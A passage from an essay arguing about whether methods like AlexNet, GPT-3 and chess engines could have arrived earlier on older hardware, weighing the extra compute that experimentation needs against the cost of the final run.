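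The most damaging objection is that people may need better hardware to discover a method than to use it. Karpathy could test an idea in a few minutes. On the 1989 workstation, each test would have taken three to twelve days, and fifty tests would have taken five to twenty months. Stockfish's developers check their changes by playing thousands of fast games. A good 2021 processor examines positions more than 500 times as fast as a 1999 Pentium III, so an hour of this testing would have taken the Pentium over three weeks. Stockfish could beat Kasparov on a 1997 desktop, but it is that strong partly because its developers had the computers of the 2010s to test it on.

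Some methods also outperform older ones only at scale. Karpathy tried a miniature transformer on the digits and could not match the old convolutional design. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew as they increased the compute. Someone who had invented the transformer in 1989 might have tested it, found it worse and given it up.

Counting the cost of experiments as well as the final run answers part of this objection. It moves AlexNet's compute date from 2007 to 2009, but the contest images still didn't exist then, so the resource wait does not change. Experiments raised GPT-3's hardware cost to about three and a half times that of the final run. Carey's guesses imply a similar ratio for AlphaGo Zero, so the slack at DeepMind's budget remains two to three years.

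The correction matters far more for the longer reruns. The recipes for chess and digit reading came from decades of experiments on faster machines, which nobody in 1989 or 1997 could have paid for. Those dates show only what the machines could have run. It is more believable that AlexNet and GPT-3 could really have come two or three years earlier, because people found the missing methods on hardware only slightly better than what was already on sale.
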